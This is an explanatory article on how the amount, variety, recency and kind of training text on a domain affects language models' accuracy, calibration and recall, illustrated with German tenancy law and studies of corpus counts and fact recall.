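# How uneven training-data coverage across domains affects language model judgment

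## What judgment tasks and training-data coverage are

Large language models produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from a very large body of writing, including web pages, books, code, articles, court rulings and whatever else their developers could gather. That writing covers some subjects much more than others. It contains far more about American constitutional law, for example, than about the parking bylaws of a small German town. Users now ask models about both kinds of subject, and they ask for judgments such as diagnoses, rulings, forecasts and grades as well as facts. How much a model's answer can be trusted may depend on how well its training text covered the subject.

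In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) credits this stage with both the model's fluency and its broad knowledge of the world. Post-training follows, and includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus and usually narrower in topic. The paper also describes a middle stage, intermediate in size, with more specialised material such as code and mathematics. Developers can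 therefore add data later for a field that is scarce in the pretraining corpus if they think it worth the effort, but probably nobody does this for most obscure fields.

### Three questions about a tenancy

A domain is a field of practice or subject matter, and it can be as narrow as German tenancy law. Some questions in a domain only require recalling a rule, such as how much notice a landlord in Germany must give. The notice period is about three months, rising to six once the tenant has lived there for five years and to nine after eight. Others require applying the rule to a clear case, such as working out that a tenant who moved in six years ago is entitled to six months' notice.

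Suppose instead that the landlord wants the flat for his pregnant daughter, who works around the corner, and that the tenant is an eighty-four-year-old woman with early dementia who knows nobody outside the building. German law lets a tenant object if leaving would be a hardship that the landlord's legitimate interests cannot justify. It has no formula for comparing the tenant's dementia with the daughter's commute, so somebody has to weigh the two and decide.

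That third question is a judgment task, meaning that someone must weigh incomplete or conflicting considerations and reach a decision. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, makes a related distinction between rule-recall, rule-application and rule-conclusion (stating the legal outcome). A question about the outcome can still be easy, though. The dementia case is a judgment task because its considerations conflict. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test built from executives' business decisions, describes such work as having no single perfect answer but a professional standard that practitioners can recognise.

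The wording of a question does not reveal whether it calls for judgment. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigned five emergency physicians to each of 667 patient messages and case descriptions and asked the same question every time: how soon does this person need care? The study then split the cases into 450 on which the physicians largely agreed and 217 on which their agreement was barely above chance (0.041 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sorting the cases this way guarantees a gap in agreement between the groups, so the informative result is that about a third of the cases were disputed. A test labeled "medicine" or "law" may contain many judgment tasks or almost none.

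### Coverage and its four parts

Coverage is the amount and kind of text in the training data that is relevant to a domain's tasks. Its four parts are volume, variety, recency, and kind of text. Volume is the amount of text, which researchers count in several ways. Variety is the range of sources and situations the text comes from. Recency is whether the text extends to the period the question concerns.

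A large collection of text can still cover a domain poorly. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) uses 182,155 decisions of French first-instance civil courts, collected in July 2025 from the justice ministry's open database. At that time, only 86 of the 164 courts had put any decisions online, so even a model trained on the whole collection would have seen decisions from only about half the courts. The database also held no decisions from before December 2023, so a model whose training text ended in autumn 2023 could not have learned from any of them.

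As for kind, three sorts of text matter most here. Stated facts are sentences such as "this drug thins the blood". Written rules include statutes, clinical guidelines and marking schemes. Worked decisions record a particular case together with the reasons for the decision and its outcome. Worked decisions look like the most useful of these for judgment, because they show how a practitioner traded one consideration against another, but that is an inference from what the texts contain and not a measured effect. (Some expertise never reaches paper at all.)

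German law is an example of a field with many rules but few public decisions. *Challenges and Opportunities for Visual Analytics in Jurisprudence* (2024) counts over 90,000 federal norms and regulations, and most federal and state statutes are online. *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, the German digital-industry association, reports that only about 3.5% of the decisions that civil and administrative courts made in 2023 and 2024 were in public databases. For civil cases in the regional courts, the share was about 1.3%. *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, a working group of Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, gives publication rates of 8.2% for the higher regional courts, 67.3% for the higher administrative courts, and 100% of reasoned decisions for the top federal courts.

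Both publications take their percentages from one count by the data team of the broadcaster SWR, so they do not confirm each other. The count also left out the local courts, where disputes over rented homes begin. Even with a low publication rate, the number of published decisions can be large. North Rhine-Westphalia alone had 210,406 online in February 2026. The more serious problem is that courts and parties mostly publish decisions they think noteworthy, as Bitkom points out, and the everyday work of the lower courts looks different. A model trained on every public German ruling could still make skewed predictions about how an ordinary hardship case ends. Publication also shows only that the text was available, not that any developer used it.

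A related term is the long tail, meaning the many facts and topics that each appear rarely in the training data. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) say that the literature has no agreed definition, and they sort rarity by language, culture, specialism and time. Rarity by time includes both events after training ended and history that few people discuss online. Coverage describes a domain as a whole, but every domain has a long tail, including the well-covered ones. Medicine, for example, has an enormous literature but also includes thousands of rare diseases.

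### Two ways to go beyond the training data

Extrapolation means answering a question that differs from the training data in ways that affect the answer. A tenancy dispute that differs from those in the training data only in its names and street does not require extrapolation.

Sometimes the input itself is unfamiliar, such as a lease for a type of housing that did not exist when training ended, or a complaint in a dialect that hardly anyone writes down. One can at least try to detect such an input by comparing it with text known to be familiar.

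An ordinary-looking question is riskier when the training data doesn't contain its answer. Suppose a tenant asks, in words thousands of people have used before, whether her town charges a levy on second homes. Bitkom notes that German towns may announce their bylaws in printed gazettes. The one text that answers her question may therefore never have reached the web. Because rules differ between jurisdictions, the training data may also contain many nearly identical questions with answers that are correct for other places. Badhe and colleagues report a similar pattern from earlier studies, in which models that do well on standard bar-exam questions often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedure and rarely cited cases.

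### Measuring accuracy, calibration and detection

Two imaginary models, A and B, each answer ten questions with known answers and give a confidence level for each. Model A gives 90% on five questions and gets four right, then gives 50% on the other five and gets three right. Model B gives 70% every time and gets seven right.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, 0.70 for both. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, and a common summary of it is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

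ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model A has a gap of 0.10 in each bin (0.8 against 0.9, and 0.6 against 0.5), so its ECE is 0.10. Model B has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) is zero for both models, because A's two gaps cancel and B has none.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. A's four correct answers at 90% add 0.01 each, the wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, and the five answers at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per question. B's seven correct answers add 0.09 each and its three wrong answers add 0.49 each, for the same total.

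AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. Here the detector is low confidence, and the bad cases are wrong answers. A's three wrong answers and seven right ones form 21 pairs. The wrong answer has lower confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and higher confidence in 3, so A's AUROC is (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or 0.62. Every pair ties for B, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC can also score detectors of unfamiliar inputs, with those inputs as the bad cases.

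| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC of low confidence as an error detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Model B's confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to check, whereas Model A's is slightly miscalibrated but gives some indication of which answers are wrong.

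Models can differ in calibration far more than in accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the true age. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate (53.0% and 53.8%), but their confidence averaged 79.8% and 53.4%, respectively.

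The eleven models, which are now an older generation, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern complicates the study of coverage. If a model is overconfident in a field with little training data, the cause may be the lack of data or the difficulty of the questions.

### Scoring a judgment when experts disagree

All of these measures need a right answer for comparison. A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but there may never be a right answer for a hardship ruling, so the usual substitute is the majority vote of a panel.

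*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how that substitution affects experts' scores. If three in five experts choose the majority answer, another equally competent expert has an expected accuracy of only about 0.6, and about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If nine in ten agree, that chance is 99%. Results from chest X-rays, which five radiologists labeled and three others were tested on, fit this calculation. The three averaged 0.95 accuracy where the panel was close to unanimous and 0.63 where it had split three to two.

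Disputed cases also make weak models look better than they are. When the task was to spot devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on the near-unanimous images, over 22 points ahead of the two models reported in detail. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.) On the images where experts were split, the radiologists fell to 0.72, below the models' score of about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement. Splits of this size are not unusual. *ER-Reason* (2025), a test built from emergency-room notes, cites 54% exact agreement between physicians who scored candidate diagnoses.

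Another approach keeps the physicians' disagreement and scores models against it. For the 217 disputed cases, Linzmayer and colleagues sampled each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' answers. If three physicians say "within two days" and two say "emergency department now", a model that answers "now" all five times fails to reflect that disagreement, even though "now" is defensible. None of the twelve models matched the physicians closely, and their answers were generally more concentrated. Because five samples from one model are not quite equivalent to five people, the researchers also replaced one physician's answer with the model's and checked whether the panel's median answer changed. It did in 32% to 39% of substitutions.

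Arnal and colleagues had two experts independently grade each long written answer using a five-part rubric, a checklist specific to the question, and a ranking of all the answers. The experts' rankings agreed only modestly (0.34 to 0.43 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation), with the checklist producing the most agreement. Grades like these can still separate a better model from a worse one over hundreds of questions, but a single grade is weak evidence. On 33 questions, the experts who had written the questions and checklists also wrote reference answers. Those answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, compared with 61.9% for the best model on the full set of questions, but some of that lead must come from the experts knowing what was on the checklists.

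## Measuring how much relevant text a domain has

Developers rarely publish the text their models learned from. The clearest exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data of its Olmo models, including the pretraining corpus Dolma. Anyone can search an open corpus like Dolma and count how much text it has on a domain, but outsiders have to estimate this for most commercial models.

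### Searching an open corpus

A count depends heavily on the search terms. For the dispute over the eighty-four-year-old tenant, the German word "Miete" (rent) would probably turn up mostly advertisements for flats. "Eigenbedarf" (the landlord's own need for the flat) and "§ 574 BGB" (the section of the civil code on hardship objections) are much closer to the decision. "Härtefall" (hardship case) is also relevant, but it would inflate the count because it occurs in immigration and benefits law too. The corpus also has to suit the question. Dolma is an English collection, so searching it for German terms wouldn't show how much German text a multilingual model was trained on.

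People, places and drugs often go by several names. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, searched Dolma for every listed name of each person or place they studied and added up the counts. This catches mentions that a search for a single name would miss. A short alias can also refer to something else, so it helps to check the hits for each name before adding up the counts.

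Dolma takes up 11 terabytes, and reading it from start to finish for every search is slow. Looking up 100 names that way took He and colleagues 20 hours on 64 processors, compared with 20 minutes using an index.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a widely used index of this kind, built on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts at each position. All occurrences of "Eigenbedarf" are therefore next to each other. The program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, and the number of entries from one to the other is the count. The index needs seven bytes per token and can stay on disk. Its developers indexed 5 trillion tokens in total, and counting a phrase in RedPajama, another open corpus, took less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Cascade* (2026) describes a newer index whose median speed was about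 33 times that of infini-gram in tests on a sample of Dolma.

Phrase counts can be misleading because one long ruling can use "Eigenbedarf" forty times. Counting documents avoids this and also allows a narrower search for documents that contain both "Eigenbedarf" and "Demenz" (dementia).

Two terms can appear in the same document without the model seeing them together, because training cuts text into sequences of fixed length and can split a long ruling into several pieces. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a program that counts pairs within the training sequences. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. Whole-document counts were only slightly too high, so counting by document, which takes less computation, is probably good enough for most purposes.

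There is also some evidence that counting pairs of terms is worth the extra effort. Merullo and colleagues measured how cleanly a model represents a type of fact internally, such as which city is a country's capital. That measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms in the fact occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first term alone and 0.59 for the second.

### Topic shares of the web

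Topic classification labels every page in a corpus, whereas a phrase search finds only what someone thought to search for. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified a 200-billion-token corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used large language models to label each page in a sample with one of 24 topics, trained a much smaller model to imitate those labels, and ran it on the whole corpus. They did the same for 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial.

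Excluding the 14% of pages on which the large model was unsure, the small model matched it on 93.5% of pages overall and on 87.1% for the topic with the lowest agreement. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human readers.

Health made up 6.5% of the corpus, or about 13 billion tokens. Crime and law made up 3.1%, less than half the share of sports and fitness (7.3%). Before training, developers usually apply a quality filter, which scores the pages and keeps those that score highest. Wettig and colleagues tried two common filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fastText. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, while DCLM-fastText favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

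| Topic | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Education and jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Before filtering, there is about twice as much text on health as on crime and law. The ratio is 6.5 after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 2.3 after filtering with DCLM-fastText. Two developers could start from the same web pages and, by using different filters, end up with quite different coverage of law relative to medicine without either making a decision about law.

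Other corpora give other shares. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a classifier trained on the same kind of labels and reports 10.26% entertainment, 9.17% education and jobs, and 8.48% health. Its formats differ more. Tutorials make up 15.94% of the text, compared with 3.6% in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues before quality filtering. It reports 17 topics instead of 24, so the topic shares are not strictly comparable. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) compares sources within one Polish corpus and finds a higher proportion of legal text in the curated part than in Common Crawl. A count from Common Crawl alone can therefore understate the law that a model has seen. (The paper calls its shares approximate, and it groups law with public affairs.)

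The bigger problem for studying judgment is that the categories are so broad. Wettig and colleagues put renting in "Home & Hobbies", along with gardening and toys. They put financial litigation under finance and lawmaking under politics. Their "Legal Notices" format, which makes up 0.6% of the corpus, consists of documents like privacy policies and terms of service, and there is no format for court rulings. Topic shares are useful for comparing whole fields, but they don't show how much text there is on a domain as narrow as German tenancy law. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the same method could divide each topic further.

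### Reading a sample of the hits

Phrase counts and topic shares don't measure how much of the text shows somebody making a decision, so the only way to find out is to read some of it.

In an invented example, a search finds 1,000,000 documents on personal finance and 20,000 on a branch of administrative law. A researcher reads a random sample from each and notes which documents contain a worked decision. The share is 4% in personal finance, where most pages are general advice or advertising, and 30% in the branch of administrative law, where courts publish rulings.

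| | Domain A | Domain B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents found | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 : 1 |
| Share with a worked decision | 4% | 30% | |
| Estimated worked decisions | 40,000 | 6,000 | about 7 : 1 |

Domain A still has more worked decisions, but its advantage has shrunk from 50:1 to about 7:1. It is an open question which ratio better predicts a model's judgment, but the second seems more relevant because of what worked decisions contain, as explained earlier.

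If the researcher read 200 documents per domain, the 4% rests on eight documents, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 3:1 to 14:1. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from domain A, so it makes sense to read more documents there. With 1,000 documents from A and the same 200 from B, the interval narrows to roughly 5:1 to 10:1. It also helps to write down what counts as a worked decision before reading, and to have a second person label some of the same documents.

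### Borrowing counts from an open corpus

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can count relevant text in an open corpus and assume that the secret one is similar. This assumption is reasonable because most large corpora draw on the same web, but it needs testing. He and colleagues test it indirectly.

The researchers used facts that are true in both directions. For example, if Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. They chose pairs in which one name appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times, then asked models to confirm the fact in each direction. A model that simply knew the fact would do equally well in both.

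OLMo2-32B, which was trained on Dolma data, confirmed 70.9% of marriages when the common name came first and 45.0% when the rare name did. The difference disappeared when both names were common. He and colleagues then used the same Dolma counts to test two models whose training data is undisclosed. Llama 3.1-8B confirmed 73.7% of marriages with the common name first and 55.4% with the rare name first, while Qwen2.5-7B confirmed 32.0% and 22.1%. The results for siblings were similar.

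The pattern did not always hold. For places that border each other, OLMo2-32B showed no significant difference in the rarest group, while Llama and Qwen did slightly better with the rare name first.

This is decent evidence that Dolma counts can separate very common names from very rare ones for other models too. It is weak evidence that they can make finer distinctions, because the names in each pair differed in frequency by a factor of at least 100. Nobody could compare the Dolma counts with the true counts in the training data for Llama or Qwen. The evidence also covers only English names and simple facts, so the approach could fail badly for a professional domain in which one developer had licensed a large private archive.

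Counts from a database are a worse substitute for training-data counts than counts from another corpus. Some earlier researchers estimated how common an entity is from the number of entries about it in Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia. He et al. compared those numbers with counts in the Dolma corpus and found a correlation of only 0.29, with both on a logarithmic scale.

### Predicting frequency from inside the model

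The other option is to look for traces of frequency in the model itself. Merullo and colleagues started from the observation that a model's handling of some types of fact is surprisingly simple. As a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a long list of numbers representing Miles Davis and, many steps later, another list from which it produces "trumpet". For some types of fact, one linear formula approximates the whole computation:

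o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the list of numbers for the subject (Miles Davis) and o is the list that leads to the object (trumpet). The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each type of fact. The formula tends to work well for types of fact whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, so how well it works might be used to estimate how common the terms are.

They gave their prediction model the following information:

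- how often the formula leads to the same answer as the full model (faithfulness), and the log probability it gives the correct answer
- how often changing the subject's numbers, as the formula prescribes, shifts the model towards a different chosen answer (causality), and how often that answer becomes the model's top choice
- the full model's own log probability for the correct answer, and its average accuracy over five trials

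The prediction model was a random forest that averaged the outputs of 100 decision trees. Merullo and colleagues trained it on OLMo-7B, where they knew the true counts, and tested it on types of fact left out of its training.

About 70% of its predictions for the object's frequency were within a factor of ten of the truth. The mean absolute error was 2.1 on a natural-log scale, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about eight. With only the model's log probabilities and accuracy as input, the error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67. Including information about the formula greatly reduced the error, but a factor of eight is still large.

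The real test is whether the random forest works on a model it wasn't trained on. After training on OLMo, it predicted 65% of object frequencies to within a factor of ten for GPT-J, an older model with a different corpus. Guessing the average frequency every time got 31%. When the random forest was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it got 49%, a small improvement over the 41% from guessing the average.

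Some individual predictions were far off. The prediction for the constellation Boötes was 974,550 mentions, but the actual count was 2,817. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the prediction for her was 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's.

The method was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often two terms occur together, which is usually the more interesting number for measuring coverage. It also works only for terms that fit into simple relations like "mother of", which excludes judgments such as weighing a tenant's dementia against a daughter's commute. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't be applied to a model available only through a company's website or programming interface.

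An error of this size would make the 50:1 gap in the invented example hard to measure and the 7:1 gap practically impossible. Averaging over many terms would help if the errors were independent, but the constellation result suggests that errors can affect whole types of fact at once.

### Testing whether one text was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a specific document, such as a particular ruling. The tester computes a score for the text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the score is above some threshold. Most scores rely on the probabilities the model gives to the words, because these tend to be a little higher for text the model trained on. They are also higher for easy text, so many methods try to correct for that. One, called Zlib, adjusts for how well an ordinary compression program can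 shrink the text.

Earlier tests often overstated how well these methods worked. Several compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, so a method could score well just by detecting the text's age.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a stricter test with OLMo 2, whose training data is fully public. They matched texts from the training data with texts from outside it on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. They also searched the training data with infini-gram and discarded any outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared there. As a check, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups using only the words of each text, without access to the model. Its average AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing, so no obvious differences in wording remained between the groups.

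The best of the 18 methods tested reached an average AUROC of 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest, did as well as any other. On pretraining text, which matters most for the coverage of ordinary domains, Zlib averaged only 0.59. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Results improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion.

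Pooling the scores of thousands of rulings from the same court strengthens a weak signal, but it also strengthens the effect of irrelevant differences between the groups of texts being compared. When Shi and colleagues deliberately let the two groups differ, AUROC changed by up to 0.42. A comparison of rulings from before and after a model's training cutoff would have this problem, because the rulings differ in date, in the laws they cite and in the events they describe.

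At present, then, membership inference can't settle whether a model has read a given ruling. Even a perfect version would leave open how much similar text the model had seen. (Finding similar text in an open corpus is a separate idea, and it may be useful as a warning sign for unfamiliar questions.)

### What the counts miss

Even in a fully open corpus, a good count differs from what the model learned from, partly because of copies. If forty websites reprint the same ruling, a search finds forty documents but only one decision. Developers remove many duplicates before training, along with pages they consider junk. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens and had 200 billion left after basic filtering and deduplication. It is therefore best to count in the final version of a corpus and to check the sample for remaining duplicates.

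A phrase search can also undercount relevant text, because some of it paraphrases the search term. A search for "Eigenbedarf" will miss a newspaper story about a tenant whose landlord wants her flat for his daughter if the story never uses the word.

Developers also change how often each kind of text appears in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a web collection of 8 trillion tokens, divided by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality into 480 groups, so that the developers could use more or less of each. According to *Topic Over Source* (2025), the developers of Llama 3.1 found that cutting back on categories that dominate the web, such as entertainment, improved the model. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues (2026) experimented with 1-billion-parameter models and found that their best mixture matched the performance of the natural proportions in about a third as many training steps.

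Chen and colleagues limit how many times the model may be trained on the same text. If that limit is k, a topic with N tokens can make up at most k × N ÷ R of a training run of R tokens. With k = 4 and R = 1 trillion, a topic with 5 billion tokens can supply up to 20 billion, or 2% of training. A developer might also use almost none of it. Two domains with the same token count could therefore make up very different shares of training, and one could tell only from the developer's mixing weights.

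Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, makes document counts harder to interpret. A developer could turn one court ruling into a thousand exercises with different names and amounts. A search would then find a thousand documents, all based on the same judge's reasoning.

Training after pretraining can also matter, even when it uses far less text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted the phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious. They were almost absent from the pretraining corpora of two families of small models but common in the example conversations used later. For OLMo 2, those conversations came to around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, but they were enough to make the model talk as an AI by default. A manner of speaking is probably easier to teach this way than the ability to weigh evidence in a hardship case. Still, if a company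 paid lawyers to write ten thousand worked tenancy decisions for this stage, no search of the public web would find them.

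## How the amount of text affects what a model knows

Language models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training data. The evidence is strong for simple facts, and some of it comes from experiments in which researchers changed the training data and trained a new model. Nearly all of it concerns names, dates and numbers, so it is mostly indirect evidence about judgment.

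### Trivia questions and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to connect a model's answers to its training data on a large scale, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. To study a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises different names for the same person or place. A document that mentions both may not answer the question. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

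The models answered closed-book, meaning without documents, search or other tools. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right when its training data contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55% right when it contained about 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the rise was even, going from 1,000 documents to 10,000 helped no more than going from ten to 100.

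How often the two names appeared together mattered more for accuracy than how often either one appeared, as Merullo and colleagues also found. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the frequency of a single name was unrelated to accuracy.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately people answered a second set of questions, and people were most accurate on the rarest facts. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The results therefore show that the rare questions were easy to answer from a page, but give little evidence of how hard they would be to answer from memory.

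A retraining experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, so the deletion made little difference there.

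The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Training a third model without a random 30% of the documents would have shown how much of the drop came from the smaller corpus. Still, a slight general decline probably can't explain a large drop on the questions for which the most text was deleted.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried retrieval, finding relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. When they supplied a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. Models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, reversing the usual pattern. An ordinary search program that picked three paragraphs also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, although it was a little worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts. Evidently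 the models could use a rare fact when they were given it, and had done poorly without the passages because they didn't know it.

The study's forecast about larger models is less useful. By extending the trend from existing models, the study estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well (elsewhere the paper gives more than a quintillion). The estimate assumes that nothing improves except size, so it is a poor guide to models trained years later on different data.

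Another result supports borrowing counts from an open corpus. Across five corpora, the document counts for the same trivia questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one large English corpus is usually common in the others, at least for the kind of fact that appears in trivia quizzes.

### The same facts in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of OLMo-7B from the start of training up to about 1.7 trillion tokens, whereas most studies test only the finished model. They asked about 1,197 facts in each of twelve languages and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appear together in the mostly English Dolma corpus.

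In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts after 209 billion tokens, about an eighth of the way through training, and barely improved after that. Recall in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off even earlier, far below English. Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving for longer, perhaps because they share an alphabet and many names with English.

At the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93 across all languages. But that probability is for groups of facts, and frequency predicts recall of individual facts much less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would know a fact if it appeared in at least a certain number of documents. Even with the best-fitting cutoff, the accuracy of these predictions ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English it was 82%,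 only slightly better than assuming that the model knew every fact, since it recalled about 80% of them.

The model also knew some facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Korean, it correctly recalled 238 facts that fell below the cutoff of 402 documents. Liu and colleagues think it mostly learned such facts from English text. In support, they found that when the model got a rare fact right, its internal representation of the question was closer to that of the English version than when it got one wrong. But many of the rare facts it got right involved relations with few possible answers, such as continent or religion, so it could have guessed some of them. The researchers didn't retrain the model without the English text, which would have settled the matter.

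This kind of transfer matters for any field with little text in the local language. It was limited even in this study, and worked best for names. A rule of German tenancy law would probably transfer less easily, because it has no near-identical English form the way "Bulgària" has "Bulgaria", but the study included no legal rules.

### Recalling one account and missing the other

A model can know the usual answer to a question and still miss a competing one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions on which published sources disagree. The researchers started with web pages that the DCLM-fastText quality filter would discard. They used one language model to find pages that contradicted each other and another to write the questions. An automated web search then had to find independent support for each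 answer, and human reviewers checked the results.

One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date. Some sources give 26 August 1910 and others 27 August, which was the day of her baptism. The models' instructions were to list all the answers they remembered if reputable sources disagreed. An answer counted as complete if it included every documented account, partial if it included only some, and failed if it included none or added a wrong one.

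The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely and 45.3% partially, and failed on 2.4%. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters reduced failures more than it increased complete answers. Failures fell from 81.4% to 8.5%, while complete answers rose from 1.7% to 32.3% and partial answers from 17.0% to 59.2%.

"Low-exposure" describes the pages, not necessarily the facts on them. Mother Teresa's birthday, for example, isn't obscure. Some of the less common accounts may also be mistakes, and a model loses very little by leaving those out. The 1,094 questions cover only 402 disagreements, because many of them ask about the same disagreement in different words.

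To test whether the amount of text mattered, Pan and colleagues counted the documents in an open corpus that supported each account, excluding the pages they had used to build the question. They then fitted a regression on both counts to estimate how results change with one count while the other stays fixed. The table shows the change, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of each count.

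| More documents supporting | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| the less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When the common account has more support, models are more likely to give at least one correct answer but slightly less likely to give both. When the less common account has more support, models tend to give both answers instead of only one. Support was counted in a substitute corpus, and other differences between the questions could partly explain these associations.

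If the pattern holds more widely, a large volume of text on a domain does not ensure that a model will recall both sides when nearly all of the text supports one. A model might have been trained on thousands of pages about a landlord's right to reclaim a flat and only a few about a tenant's right to object. In a judgment task, the rarely mentioned consideration could decide the case, and a model that doesn't recall it can't weigh it. ElephantBench tests only whether models recall such considerations, not how they weigh them.

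Results also varied widely by field. Averaged over the models, the share of complete answers was 38.7% for people, organizations and events, 22.7% for news and public information, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining exposure may explain part of this variation. Developers often train on Wikipedia several times, and it contains much more about prominent people than about product prices or vote counts.

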